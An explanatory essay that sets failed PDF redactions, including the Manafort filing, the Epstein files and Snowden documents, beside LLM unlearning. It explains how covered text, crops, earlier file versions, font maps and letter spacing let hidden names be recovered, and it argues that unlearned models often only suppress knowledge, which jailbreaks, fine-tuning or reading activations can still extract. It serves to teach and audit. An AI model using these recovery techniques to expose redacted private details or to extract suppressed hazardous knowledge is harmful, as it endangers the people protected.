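# What failed document redactions teach about proving that a language model has forgotten something

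## Redaction, unlearning and what it means for information to be gone

Redaction means removing or obscuring part of a document before releasing it. People did this for centuries with black markers and scissors, as Bland, Iyer and Levchenko recount in *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022). Today they mostly use software, often on PDF files. Unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen information, such as a private person's address or the steps for making a pathogen more dangerous.

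Anyone can check a redaction in a minute by looking at the page, or check unlearning by asking the model about what it was supposed to forget. Both can pass these checks while the information is still in the file or the model. Proving that a language model has forgotten something therefore requires knowing what it means for information to remain, which is easier to explain first with a PDF.

### What a PDF file contains

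A PDF is a file of instructions that a viewer program follows to draw the page each time someone opens the file. King (2005), in *Introduction to the Insides of PDF*, takes apart a file that displays only two words but contains six numbered objects. One describes the page, another holds the drawing instructions, and the rest supply the font and link the objects into a document. Bigger files add images, links, annotations and metadata (information about the document, such as its author and the software that produced it).

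Text sits among the drawing instructions as a string of characters in parentheses. A line that names a source, with a black box over the name, could look like this inside the file:

```
BT
/F1 12 Tf
72 700 Td
(Source: Jane Doe) Tj
ET
0 g
115 696 55 14 re f
```

The first five lines set the font and size, move to a position on the page (measured in units of 1/72 inch from the lower left corner) and paint the string. The last two set the colour to black and fill a rectangle over "Jane Doe". The rectangle covers the name because, under the rules in Adobe's (1996) manual for version 1.2 of the format, the page begins blank and each new mark hides whatever lies beneath it. This changes only the painted page and leaves the string in the fourth line intact, so a reader can still select, copy and paste it.

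This is an overlay redaction, which covers the text but leaves it in the file. Bland and colleagues call it "nonexcising". An excising redaction deletes the text itself, so that the fourth line becomes `(Source: ) Tj`. The two can look identical on the screen. Even after a proper excision, the exact spacing of the surrounding letters may rule out most candidates for the missing word.

Text can also survive outside the string on the page. Scanning software often adds a layer of recognised text to the image of a page so that people can search it, and blackening the image does not change that layer. Text can also remain from earlier saves, because Adobe designed PDF so that a program can save changes by appending them to the end of the file and leaving the original data intact. This makes saving quick and lets a user undo a saved change later. The PDF Association, the format's industry body,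 describes the same mechanism in the current standard, where deleting an object only marks it as free.

Wyatt explains in *A case study in PDF forensics* (2025) that viewers read a PDF from the end and so display the newest version. If nothing in that version refers to an old object, ordinary PDF software will not show it, although its bytes are still there. If someone deletes Jane Doe's name and saves the change by adding a new version to the file, the file still contains her name even though the current page no longer shows it.

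### Where a language model keeps a fact

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It represents the text as lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer changes these numbers in a way that depends on the model's weights, which are also numbers, often many billions of them.

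In pretraining, the developer sets the model's weights by running it over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting them to make the true next token more probable. These adjustments, made by gradient descent, reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, chosen set of texts, for instance to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant.

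Suppose that many pretraining documents name Jane Doe as the source. The model will learn to give "Jane" a high probability after "The source was", but no line in the weights corresponds to the string in the PDF. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), facts are entangled, so an attempt to change one can damage unrelated ones. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that no single layer is responsible for a given fact, and that for most of the facts examined, the model has at least one alternative set of layers that can retrieve the answer. If the route the model normally uses is blocked, it may still retrieve the fact by a longer one.

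*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) rejects the comparison between unlearning and deleting a record from a database. The training data does resemble a database, and a developer can delete a document from it and train a new model from scratch. But nobody can remove what that document contributed from a finished model. Retraining a large model is very expensive, and it requires finding all the relevant passages first. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens.

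Unlearning is an attempt to get a similar result with less computation. The usual goal is a model that behaves like a reference model, a comparable one that never trained on the unwanted material.

### How unlearning methods work

Most unlearning methods need two collections of text, a forget set of material the model should lose and a retain set of material it should keep.

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set: it nudges the weights so that the true tokens become less probable. The loss has no upper limit, because the negative logarithm of a probability grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. Left to run, the procedure can ruin the model for everything else. Gradient difference adds a counterweight. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write its objective as

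total loss = −(forget loss) + α × (retain loss),

and ordinary training then makes this total as small as possible. The number α sets how much the retain set counts, and with α at zero only gradient ascent is left. Another common method, negative preference optimization, eases off as the forget loss gets high, as *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) describes.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead. The developer picks a layer and a fixed random vector, then trains the model so that its activations for forget-set texts move towards that vector. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) describes a second training term that keeps the activations for retain-set texts close to those of the original model. When the forbidden subject comes up, the later layers receive something close to noise, and the model's answers become incoherent.

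Developers can also train the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger turn each incorrect option of a multiple-choice question into a plain statement, then train the model on these false statements in the normal way. A milder variant replaces the answers in the forget set with some form of "I don't know".

These objectives reward a change in the model's output on the forget set or, with RMU, in the activations at a chosen layer. None of them measures whether the fact is still in the weights. Training might lower the loss by destroying the fact, but it might lower it just as much by covering the fact, as the black rectangle covers text that is still in the document.

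Some measures leave the model's weights unchanged. A developer can put a filter between the model and the user, or add a hidden instruction telling the model to act ignorant. Bogen and colleagues observe that people now call these measures unlearning too, although arguably nothing has been unlearned. Liu notes the irony that the instruction works best on subjects the model has learned well, because feigning ignorance convincingly requires detailed knowledge.

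### Not shown, hard to reach, not present

Information that no longer appears in a document or a model's answers can be in one of three conditions. It may be *not shown*, like a name under a redaction box, which anyone can recover by copying the text, or a fact that a model gives only when the question is reworded. It may be *hard to reach*, like an earlier save inside a PDF, which takes some forensic skill to recover, or a fact that comes out of a model only when someone reads the activations or fine-tunes the weights. Or it may be *not present*, in which case no amount of skill or effort can recover it.

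The line between "not shown" and "hard to reach" is blurry and depends on who is trying to get the information. For a language model, both count as suppression, meaning the information is still in the model but no longer appears in ordinary answers. Removal means that no method can get the information out of the weights.

Bogen and colleagues use "removal" differently, to mean eliminating the influence of particular training data. Retraining without a document eliminates that document's influence with certainty, but the new model may still be able to produce the information in it, because other documents contain the same information or because the model can infer it. In one of their examples, a company retrains a model without one person's records. A user then enters some public details about that person, and the model produces a correct and sensitive statement about the person's health,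 based on what it learned from the records of similar people.

How much forgetting is enough depends on why someone wants it.

Privacy demands usually concern data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", lets people require companies to erase their personal data, with some exceptions. Machine-learning researchers often read it as also covering models trained on that data, though Bogen and colleagues stress that this reading is still in dispute. If Article 17 does cover models, suppression probably would not meet its requirement for erasure.

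Copyright puts more weight on a model's output. It protects the expression in a work, not its facts or ideas, so a rights holder's complaint is often that a model produces text or images too close to the original. Good suppression might at least partly address that complaint, but it is hard to do thoroughly because no program can decide what a court would find "substantially similar".

Hazardous knowledge is the most demanding case. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with bioweapons or cyberattacks, but users get around the refusals with jailbreaks, prompts written for that purpose. Deeb and Roger find unlearning appealing here because it would give stronger assurance, since a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that isn't in the weights. Unlearning gives that assurance only if it removes the knowledge. If the model still holds the knowledge in suppressed form, unlearning is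 just another obstacle like refusal, and a weak one when the developer has published the weights and anyone can fine-tune them.

### Counting what is left in bits

In information theory, mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, in bits. If a memo hides the name of one of eight equally likely employees, identifying that person takes three yes-or-no questions, so the name carries 3 bits (log₂ 8 = 3). If the memo leaves the employee's department visible, and the eight people are spread over four departments with two in each, the department narrows the candidates to two. One question remains, so the memo has leaked 2 of the 3 bits.

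The mutual information between the name X and the clue Y is I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about the name without the clue and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty with it. In this example, that is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. If all eight people had worked in one department, the clue would have left the uncertainty at 3 bits and the mutual information would have been zero. When some names are more likely than others, the uncertainty starts below 3 bits because a guesser can favor the more likely names.

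Researchers have applied mutual information to both redaction and unlearning, so the information left after either can be measured in bits. For Bland and colleagues, X is a redacted word and Y is the position of the letters around it. For Deeb and Roger, X is the answer to a question and Y is the model's weights after unlearning, and they count the answer as removed only if the mutual information is zero. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) splits what a model's internal states reveal about the forgotten data into the part that unlearning removed and the part that the models before and after unlearning share. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) makes reducing mutual information a training objective for unlearning.

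The measure does not account for the effort needed to recover information. A name scrambled so well that no existing computer could unscramble it still counts in full, as long as the scrambled version determines the name. Zero bits means the information is not present, but a figure above zero could describe a fact that anyone can recover or one that almost nobody can.

A clean page or answer proves little about what remains underneath, because processing can discard information about a hidden fact but cannot add any (the data-processing inequality). A viewer computes the page from the file, so the page can reveal at most what the file contains, and usually reveals less. A model computes its answer from its internal states, so the answer cannot reveal more than those states do, leaving aside whatever the questioner types in. The inequality does not limit how much more the states can contain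 than the answer reveals. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model that the information in the output can fall to zero while the hidden states keep arbitrarily many bits, because the final step, which turns those states into words, can be insensitive to the part that carries the fact.

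## Redacted documents that still contained their text

In the simplest redaction failures, someone hid text from view but left it in the file. The best-known way is to draw a black box over the text. Text can also survive outside the visible part of a cropped page, in an earlier version stored in the same file, or in overlooked metadata. In each case the page looked right, and that was probably all anyone checked. Each kind of failure needs its own test, because a file can pass one test and fail another.

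### A black box over live text

On 8 January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, responded in a court filing to prosecutors' allegations that he had lied to them after agreeing to plead guilty. Black bars covered parts of the filing. Guardian reporter Jon Swaine was able to read some of the covered text by copying and pasting it into a new document, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Thank you to everyone who can’t redact documents properly* (2019). The Associated Press also read the hidden text that day and explained, in a report carried by WGBH (2019), that the lawyers had not blacked it out properly.

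This was an overlay redaction, in which boxes covered the text but did not remove it. The Eclectic Light Company's *PDF without Adobe*, a post on a blog about Mac software, attributes the boxes to PDFium, an open-source tool from Foxit and Google that has no true redaction function. When the blogger opened the filing in a reader that lists a PDF's text separately from its pages, every covered character appeared. Redacted text was also recovered this way from court documents served in February 2017 in the company Six4Three's lawsuit against Facebook.

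Vice did not know how the error had happened but suggested two other possible causes. One was drawing boxes in Apple's Preview program without "flattening" the file (merging added elements into the page). Vice tried this and confirmed that the redaction fails. The other was giving the words a black background in Microsoft Word and then saving the document as a PDF. Flattening doesn't always remove the hidden text, because it can turn the box into another drawing instruction and leave the text beneath it. The redaction is secure only if the software also deletes the text or converts the page to an image.

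Whoever prepared the Manafort filing must have checked little more than how it looked. They could have found the mistake in under a minute by copying everything on the page and pasting it into a plain text editor. The person releasing a document also knows which words they meant to hide, so they can search the pasted text for them, which an outsider can't do. A developer who has made a model unlearn something has the same advantage, because the forget set lists what should be gone.

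### The Epstein files of December 2025

On 19 December 2025 the US Department of Justice published thousands of files about the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as the new Epstein Files Transparency Act required. Within days, people on Reddit and TikTok were recovering blacked-out passages by copying and pasting them. *Trump Justice Department Dopes Made the Rookiest of Rookie Mistakes* (2025), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, blamed the department for placing black bars over text that was still in the files.

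*Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands' 2020 civil racketeering case*, a CNN report by Cohen, traces the faulty redactions to the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands, who had sued Epstein's estate, rather than to the Justice Department. The attorney general's office filed the document on a public docket in February 2021. It became an exhibit in a related case in March 2022, with the error intact. The Justice Department posted the whole docket on its "Epstein Library" website in December 2025. For almost five years, anyone could have read the covered text by copying it, but none of the people who refiled or reposted the document seem to have tried.

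Wyatt, writing for the PDF Association, examined the files that the department had prepared under the new law, which comprised seven datasets with 4,085 PDFs and 9,659 pages. In the files he sampled, the department had blacked out the pixels of the page image, so no text lay under the boxes. The only copyable text was the page numbers and the output of character recognition, which was often garbled. Some pages that looked like scans were probably digital documents that the department had turned into images and tilted slightly. It had also converted photographs from JPEG, which can carry the camera's serial number and location, into plain low-resolution bitmaps.

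When news outlets and social media users kept announcing "recoverable redactions", Wyatt checked several of the claims. Every page released under the law carries a Bates number (a unique identifier that lawyers stamp on documents) that begins with "EFTA". The pages with recoverable text that he traced had no such number and came from older court exhibits. He also checked a page that the Guardian had used to illustrate its story. That page did come from the new release, but its redactions were sound.

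Wyatt blamed the bad exhibits on the Justice Department's past procedures. That appears to be wrong for the document Cohen traced, because the Virgin Islands office had made the mistake before the department posted the file. Even someone making a careful correction can blame the wrong party by starting from the file instead of its history.

His finding about the seven datasets is much better supported than the accusations it answered, because he opened some of the files and looked at how the boxes were made. But he states without qualification that the department redacted the seven datasets correctly, even though he describes his sample as small and random and allows that there may be outliers. If 5% of the 4,085 files were faulty, or about 200, a random sample of, say, 60 files would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a clean sample of that size could not comfortably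 rule out that many bad files. An eighth dataset, with another 10,593 PDFs, appeared after he had finished, and he gave it only a cursory look.

Someone who claims that a redaction failed needs to show which file the text came from, who made that file, and that the text was in it. Similarly, someone who claims to have recovered a forgotten fact from a language model needs to show that they tested the model in question and that the fact came from its weights rather than from their own prompt.

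### A page hidden by a crop

A PDF page can have two sets of boundaries. The MediaBox gives the full size of the page, and the CropBox gives the part that a viewer displays. For a US Letter page, they might look like this:

```
/MediaBox [0 0 612 792]
/CropBox  [0 432 612 792]
```

The numbers are the coordinates of two opposite corners, in units of 1/72 inch. This page is 11 inches tall, but the viewer shows only the top five. The file still contains the drawing instructions for the other six inches, and changing 432 to 0 makes that part of the page visible again.

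In January 2018 The Intercept, a news site, published 22 documents from the archive that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One contained the minutes of a meeting at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. Libroot's *Going Through Snowden Documents, Part 9* (2026) reports that The Intercept had hidden part of a page using only a CropBox, a PDF setting that controls which area of a page is displayed. Libroot, an anonymous collective studying the published Snowden files, undid the crop with common PDF tools and found the whole page, including the names of intelligence staff. It blacked out the names before publishing its own image of the page.

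Nobody seems to have reported the problem for more than eight years. The document was hard to find, since The Intercept linked to it only from the text of the article and left it off the list of documents at the end. A crop is also easier to overlook than a black box, which shows readers that something is hidden. A cropped page can pass for a short excerpt. Trying to copy the hidden text in a viewer may not help, because there is nothing on the screen to select.

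The publisher could have caught this by listing both boxes for every page and inspecting any page where they differed. A difference can be harmless, since printers and publishers also crop pages for ordinary reasons, such as trimming margins. Exporting the visible area as an image and building a new PDF from it would have removed the rest of the page.

### Earlier versions inside the file

Nine months before it described the crop, the same collective had found two other Snowden documents whose PDFs still contained deleted text. The Intercept had published one in 2016 and the other in 2017. According to Electrospaces (2026), a blog that has summarised the series, someone, presumably at The Intercept, had deleted entire sections about intelligence facilities inside the United States but left in similar information about facilities abroad. The deleted sections were not visible on the page, but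 each PDF also held an earlier version of the document that included them.

In this case, whoever released the PDF had deleted the text from the page, which the Manafort lawyers had failed to do, so copying and pasting would have turned up nothing. The sections survived because the PDF was saved with an incremental update, which appends changes to the existing file.

A file's structure often shows when this has happened. Each version normally ends with the marker `%%EOF`, for "end of file". In the first PDF of the Epstein release, Wyatt found three of these markers, at the following positions, counted in bytes from the start:

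```
371775  %%EOF   original file
372994  %%EOF   first update
373978  %%EOF   second update
```

The two updates take up about 2,200 bytes because they contain just the changes. The other 371,000 or so bytes are the complete original file. Cutting the file off after the first marker would restore it.

Recovering the older versions of this file would have revealed nothing, because the last update had only added the Bates number and the department had evidently blacked out the image before it made any of the three versions. An incremental update is dangerous when it is the redaction itself, since the file then contains both the redacted page and the page as it was before. If the redaction comes first, the older versions reveal no more than the newest one.

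Counting markers is quick but doesn't prove that a file contains old versions, because PDFs optimised for the web normally have an extra marker near the start. Extracting and reading every version is safer. The Eclectic Light Company's PDF reader can extract them, and recovered five from one sample file. Someone releasing a file can prevent the problem by using "Save As" or a similar command that rewrites the whole file, then checking that no old versions remain, since programs differ in what they write.

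A check for earlier versions would have found none in the Manafort filing, because its last save had rewritten the whole file, but anyone could still copy the words under the boxes. Copying would not have recovered the redacted text from the two Snowden documents, but this check would have found earlier versions in both files.

### Metadata and orphaned objects

Text can also remain in parts of a file that never appear on a page. A PDF can store metadata in a table called the document information dictionary. Software finds this table through a reference at the end of the file. If a later update drops the reference, the table stays in the file as an orphaned object.

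Wyatt found such a table in the first PDF of the Epstein release. He had first checked the PDFs with a standard utility that lists a file's properties, and found no metadata in any of them. He found the orphaned table only when he unpacked a compressed block in the first of the two updates. The table held the date and time of processing and the names of two pieces of software the department had used. All the other files he had picked at random for that part of the work contained similar tables.

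None of this was sensitive or revealed anything about the people in the documents, and Wyatt still concluded that the department had redacted the documents properly. But the department's process was meant to remove metadata, and it left some where a properties window does not show it. An author's name could have survived in the same way. A plain search of the file's bytes would have missed it too, because compression changes how the text is stored. To be sure that nothing was left behind, a checker has to decompress every object in every version of the file, including objects that nothing refers to.

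Wyatt also found some leftovers more easily. One PDF still had its title, author and subject. It was a single page with the words "No Images Produced", which may have been an error in the department's process. More than 3,600 files still contained a comment, a line that software ignores when drawing the page. Wyatt did not investigate what it meant, but notes that thorough redaction normally removes all comments because they can reveal information.

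Tools for inspecting PDFs can be wrong. Wyatt ran two common programs, both called `pdfinfo`, on all 4,085 files to find out which version of the PDF format each one used. The first reported version 1.5 for 3,875 files, and the second for only 267. The second program was reading the version number at the start of each file and ignoring a later entry, added by an incremental update, that replaced it. It was wrong about 3,608 files, or 88%.

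A wrong version number is harmless in itself, but a checker who relied on the second program would have had no reason to suspect that most of these files contained updates, which can contain hidden earlier text. Wyatt noticed the problem only because he ran two tools and compared their results. He concludes that an examiner should never rely on a single tool.

### How common overlay redactions are

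Famous cases do not show how often redactions fail, because people notice the failures that matter to them. Two counts by Bland and colleagues, one of redaction tools and one of court documents, give a better idea.

Researchers searched the web for phrases such as "PDF redaction tool", as an ordinary user might, and collected the tools listed in the first five pages of results. Of the 11 they examined, two, PDFescape Online and PDFzorro, drew a black box and left the full text underneath. PDFzorro removed the text only if the user also chose its "lock" option, which turned the page into an image. A user of either tool could have chosen a function labelled as redaction, seen the black box appear and had no reason to suspect that the text was still there. The other nine tools deleted the text, but the spacing they left could still help someone guess it.

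For the second count, they scanned RECAP, a public archive of more than 10 million documents from US federal courts. Their program first looked for filled boxes drawn over text. This was fast but flagged many harmless rectangles, so a second step checked whether the area of each covered letter was a single colour, which would mean the letter was invisible. They then checked results by hand and found that about 4% were false alarms. In another 7%, the person redacting had properly replaced the words underneath, for instance with "REDACTED", or the box covered nothing sensitive.

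The researchers counted 710 documents with overlay redactions, which exposed 6,541 names and about 140,000 words, or roughly 200 words per document. Many of the boxes covered entire paragraphs.

That is about one document in every 14,000, but most court filings contain no redactions, so it is not the failure rate among redacted filings. It also leaves out some failures, because a program that looks for boxes over text cannot find a cropped page or an earlier version. The researchers found no overlay redactions in the three other collections they studied, which held about 23,000 documents from freedom-of-information requests, government inspectors and a national security archive. Electrospaces judges that journalists redacted the published Snowden files, around 1,200 documents, quite professionally on the whole. But Libroot undid almost every redaction in one NSA presentation published by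 Der Spiegel, revealing the full names of at least 14 employees.

Bland and colleagues sent the courts a list of the affected documents and reported the two tools to their developers. Repairing an old filing is awkward even when the fix is technically simple, because an archive that deletes the covered text alters a court record without involving its author and cannot change copies people have already downloaded.

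### Names that nobody covered

In the largest Epstein release, on 30 January 2026, some private information was never covered, so readers could see it without copying hidden text or taking a file apart. Associated Press' *Sloppy redactions in Epstein files leave uncensored nudes in* describes victims' names and faces, bank account numbers and Social Security numbers in full view. Three days later, a Justice Department lawyer told a federal court that "human or technical error" was partly responsible, and the department promised to take down flagged files, redact them and republish them.

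*Epstein files* (2026), an investigation by the German broadcaster DW, found dozens of files that still contained identifying information six months after the release. In one transcript, the department had removed a survivor's name from every page except the last, where a lawyer thanked her by name. In a recording of a call to a tip line, the caller's phone number was bleeped out, but a second copy in the same dataset included the number and the caller's full name. Each file might pass a technical inspection, since all the redactions in it could be sound. A checker would have had to search the whole release for the same name, number or recording to find the problem.

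Libroot describes a similar difference between two versions of an NSA document. The PDF that Der Spiegel published in January 2015 has a passage properly blacked out, but six months later a journalist at a conference showed a version with that passage visible. Libroot is not sure that this counts as a failure, because the journalists may have disagreed about what to hide. Either way, examining Der Spiegel's file would not have revealed that the passage was available elsewhere.

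Unlearning can fail for the same reason. If the forget set misses one of the documents that contain a fact, the fact may still be in the model after the developer processes everything in the set perfectly.

DW also tracked the department's corrections. It computed a hash for each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and compared files from the first days of the release with those on the website about two weeks later. More than 500,000 had disappeared from the site. Some others had the same filenames but different contents, and reporters who opened these found further redactions or added information. A changed hash doesn't distinguish between the two, so someone still has to read the file. DW could make the comparison only because a public preservation project had saved the original files, so the names in them also remained available after the department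 took the files down.

In April 2026 the Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, announced an audit of how the department identifies, redacts and releases these records. In July several members of Congress introduced a bill that would let survivors and state governments sue the department for breaking the original law. Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026) reports that the Republican-led committee criticised the administration on 10 November for botching the release. Two weeks later, Raw Story's *FBI security scare as it reveals own staff 'inadvertently' named* (2026) described a newly released FBI document in which the bureau acknowledged mistakenly publishing the names of its own personnel in the same files.

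## Removed text rebuilt from fonts and letter spacing

Even a redaction that deletes words from a PDF can reveal them. Software has usually already used those words to work out other parts of the file, such as the list of characters a font needs and the position of each letter on the line, and deleting the words does not update those parts. Someone who knows how the software works can use them to infer the deleted text, occasionally recovering a whole password but more often narrowing a list of possible names.

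### A clean result in 2011

*An Examination of the Redaction Functionality in Adobe Acrobat Pro* (2011), by Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Defence Signals Directorate, describes a seemingly thorough test. The agency made small PDFs with a title and two lines of text, then used Acrobat to redact one line. It varied how the file stored that line: as ordinary text, as part of an image, in earlier versions of the file, in a form field, under a drawn box, and in an encrypted file. After each redaction, it took the new file apart and looked for the deleted content. It recovered nothing and concluded that the function worked as intended.

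The agency called its analysis preliminary and said it was not a certification. Searching a file for a deleted sentence will find copies of it, but not a number elsewhere in the file whose value depends on the sentence. The report does not discuss this limit of the method.

The report happens to print a number of the relevant kind. Its extract from a redacted file includes this line, which draws the title:

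```
[(Test )1(PDF )]TJ
```

The 1 between the two strings moves "PDF" by a thousandth of the font size. This adjustment revealed nothing, since the deleted text was on another line. But researchers later used similar adjustments, too small to see, to work out deleted names.

### The password in the font map

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *An Examination of the Redaction Functionality of Adobe Acrobat Pro DC 2017* (2018) repeated the exercise on a newer version of Acrobat. The testers made their PDFs with five programs instead of one: Acrobat, Acrobat Distiller, Microsoft Word, CutePDF and LibreOffice Writer. The test page had a title and three lines, and the two lines they redacted included a password. Acrobat deleted those lines from the page text in all five files, but the testers still recovered the entire password from the CutePDF and LibreOffice files.

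A PDF's font map can hold traces of removed text. To save space, PDF software usually embeds only the characters of a font that the document uses. It may also add a font map, called a ToUnicode CMap, which links each character code in the file to an ordinary character so that people can search and copy the text. The agency found no rule in the PDF standard about the order of this table. Acrobat sorted it by Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, and Word did not use a custom table. CutePDF and LibreOffice listed characters in the order they first appeared in the text.

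Suppose a page reads "The key is 94#Kx!". A table built in order of appearance would list these characters:

```
T  h  e  (space)  k  y  i  s  9  4  #  K  x  !
```

If someone redacts the key, the page shows only "The key is", but the table still ends with the key's six characters in order, none of which appear on the page. Each character enters the table only once, so recovering a secret this way works best when its characters are not already in the table. If the key had been "keys94", only the 9 and the 4 would stand out.

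In the Australian test, the list read `Test PDFilhdanvcbmurw:@3946$(%)`. The title appears in full at the start because none of its characters repeat, and the password is presumably in the run of digits and symbols at the end. A plain search for the password would probably have missed it because the table stores each character as a separate entry.

Most redacted text would not come back this way, because an ordinary sentence on page 30 rarely contains a character that the document has not already used. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers the leak more likely in a very short document, a password with unusual symbols, or the start of a quotation set in its own font. The font matters because each one has a separate table, which stays in the file as long as any character in that font remains. The testers expected deleting all the text in a font to remove its table too, but they did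 not try it.

Acrobat also has a function for removing hidden information, but it left the table unchanged. The agency suggested that Adobe could either delete entries for characters no longer in the document or change the order of the table. Reordering would protect less, because a sorted table would still show that the missing text in the example above contained 4, 9, #, K, x and !, and six different characters can be arranged in only 720 ways.

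Until Adobe fixed the problem, the agency advised organisations to redact only PDFs made with Acrobat, Distiller or Word. It recommended checking the "Producer" field in a file's properties and treating the file as unsafe if the field was empty. This advice addressed the font map, but Word turned out to have a separate leak.

### The width of the gap

Letters in most fonts differ in width. When a tool deletes a word from a PDF, it normally leaves a gap as wide as the word so that the rest of the line stays in place. Anyone can then test whether a candidate word fits the gap. Bland and colleagues credit Claire Whelan and David Naccache with the first case study of this method. In 2004, the two placed images of printed letters into the space left by a country's name in an Iraq War memo.

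The widths that Bland and colleagues list for Times New Roman are enough to work through an example. The font's designers measured letters in units of 1/2048 of the font size. A capital L is 1,251 units wide, an e is 909, a w is 1,479, an i is 569 and an s is 797, so "Lewis" takes up 5,005 units. Suppose a memo hides the surname of one of eight employees, all equally likely to be the source:

| Surname | Width in font units | Width at 12 points |
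|---|---|---|
| Perez | 4,549 | 26.65 pt |
| Clark | 4,551 | 26.67 pt |
| Davis | 4,778 | 28.00 pt |
| Baker | 4,891 | 28.66 pt |
| Evans | 5,005 | 29.33 pt |
| Lewis | 5,005 | 29.33 pt |
| Moore | 5,461 | 32.00 pt |
| Young | 5,575 | 32.67 pt |

A gap of 5,005 units rules out everyone but Evans and Lewis, which reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 1. Every other width on the list matches a single name. The eight names have seven different widths, so someone who measures the gap and then guesses will be right seven times out of eight on average. In Courier, where every character has the same width, these five-letter names would all leave the same gap, so measuring it would not narrow the list.

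The names Perez and Clark differ in width by about 1/6000 of an inch at this size. Nobody could see that difference on the page, but a PDF stores text positions as numbers, which a program can read exactly.

Now suppose the source was someone named Mason, who is not on the list. "Mason" and "Young" are both 5,575 units wide, so the measurement would eliminate the other seven candidates and leave only Young, who was not the source.

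The method can only check which names from a supplied list fit the gap. Bland and colleagues call this list a dictionary. A shorter dictionary gives a more precise result but is more likely to omit the right name. The user therefore needs a reason, from outside the file, to believe that the dictionary contains it.

### Shifts in the letters that remain

Evans and Lewis leave gaps of the same width, but Microsoft Word can give them away through the letters that follow.

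Word lays out a document using internal letter widths that differ slightly from those in the font it embeds in the PDF. When a user chooses "Save as PDF", Word adds up the differences from left to right along each line. Once the total exceeds three thousandths of the font size, Word shifts a letter to correct for it and resets the total to zero. The place and size of each correction depend on the letters before it, including any that someone later deletes.

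As an invented example, suppose the running total is 2 thousandths after "Evans" and 0 after "Lewis", and each following letter adds half a thousandth. Word makes its correction when the total passes 3 thousandths, which happens at the third letter after "Evans" and the seventh after "Lewis". If a redaction tool deletes the name but leaves the other letters where they are, the position of the correction shows which of the two names was there.

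Bland and colleagues spent several months reverse-engineering this behaviour in Word versions from 2007 to 2019. They wrote a program, Edact-Ray, that calculates the positions each candidate would have produced and discards candidates whose positions do not match the file. It checks 80,000 candidates per second on an ordinary laptop, so it could check all 151,671 surnames in their dictionary in about two seconds.

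The researchers also tested what redaction tools leave behind. Four of the 11 tools preserved both the gap and the shifts, as did Acrobat with an option that postpones saving. Two others kept the gap's width but not the original shifts. One of these, Opentext Brava, replaced every deleted character with a space, which also revealed how many there were. Acrobat's default setting appeared to turn the page into an image, leaving only an approximate width. Adobe told the researchers that it does not do this, but the tests indicated otherwise.

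The Illinois findings are consistent with what the Australian testers saw in the Word files, where the deleted text was gone. The agency had defined success as the complete removal of redacted data from every location in the file, which did not cover the width of the gap left behind. Both rounds of Australian tests also deleted whole lines of ordinary text, so there were no letters after the redaction whose positions could reveal anything. Tests designed this way could not have found the leak, although researchers had been publishing on gap widths since 2004.

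The 2011 tests could not have found the font-map leak either, because they did not include files from CutePDF or LibreOffice. Each clean result applied only to the places the testers searched, in files from the software they used. Treating these results as evidence about redaction in general led to bad advice. Bland and colleagues think LibreOffice probably leaks less through letter positions than Word does, so someone who switched to Word in 2018 to avoid the font-map leak may have made the letter-position leak worse.

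The Illinois study has similar limits. It models Word in detail but leaves many other programs for later work, and it presents its findings as a lower bound on how many redactions are vulnerable. Similarly, a developer's report that an unlearned model passed every test covers only the extraction methods the developer tried.

### How much a name gives away

To measure the leak, the researchers simulated redactions in New York Times text. They chose a word in an article, laid out its line as a PDF, and replaced the word with each dictionary entry in turn. After deleting each entry, they recorded the gap and the positions of the remaining letters. Names that produce the same positions can't be told apart, so a name is fully exposed only if its positions are unique.

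The calculation is simpler than it may sound. Once the place in the text is fixed, the name completely determines the resulting page. The mutual information between the name X and the page Y is therefore just the uncertainty about which page will result:

I(X; Y) = H(Y | L),

where L is the place in the text. The researchers could estimate it by counting how often each pattern of positions came up, then averaging over a sample of places.

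If all 151,671 surnames were equally likely, identifying one would take 17.2 bits. When the researchers weighted the surnames by their frequency in the voter rolls of North Carolina, Ohio and Washington, the figure fell to 13.1 bits. A first and last name together came to 19.6 bits. These are the results for 10-point type with the weighted names, where a "correct guess" means picking the most common name that fits:

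| Font and software | Surname: bits leaked (of 13.1) | Surname: correct guesses | Full name: bits leaked (of 19.6) | Full name: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 2.7 | not reported | 3.1 | not reported |
| Times New Roman, no shifts | 7.8 | 28% | 9.2 | 4% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% | 13.8 | 20% |
| Calibri, no shifts | 11.4 | 66% | 13.2 | 16% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% | 15.9 | 38% |
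| Calibri, Word 2019 | 12.1 | 79% | 15.8 | 37% |

In Courier, the width of the gap left by removed text reveals only the number of characters. Letter widths vary more in Calibri, the default Office font since 2007, than in Times New Roman, so the width of the gap alone reveals most of the information needed to identify a surname. Word's shifts in letter position add less than one bit of information about a surname in Calibri, but three bits in Times New Roman.

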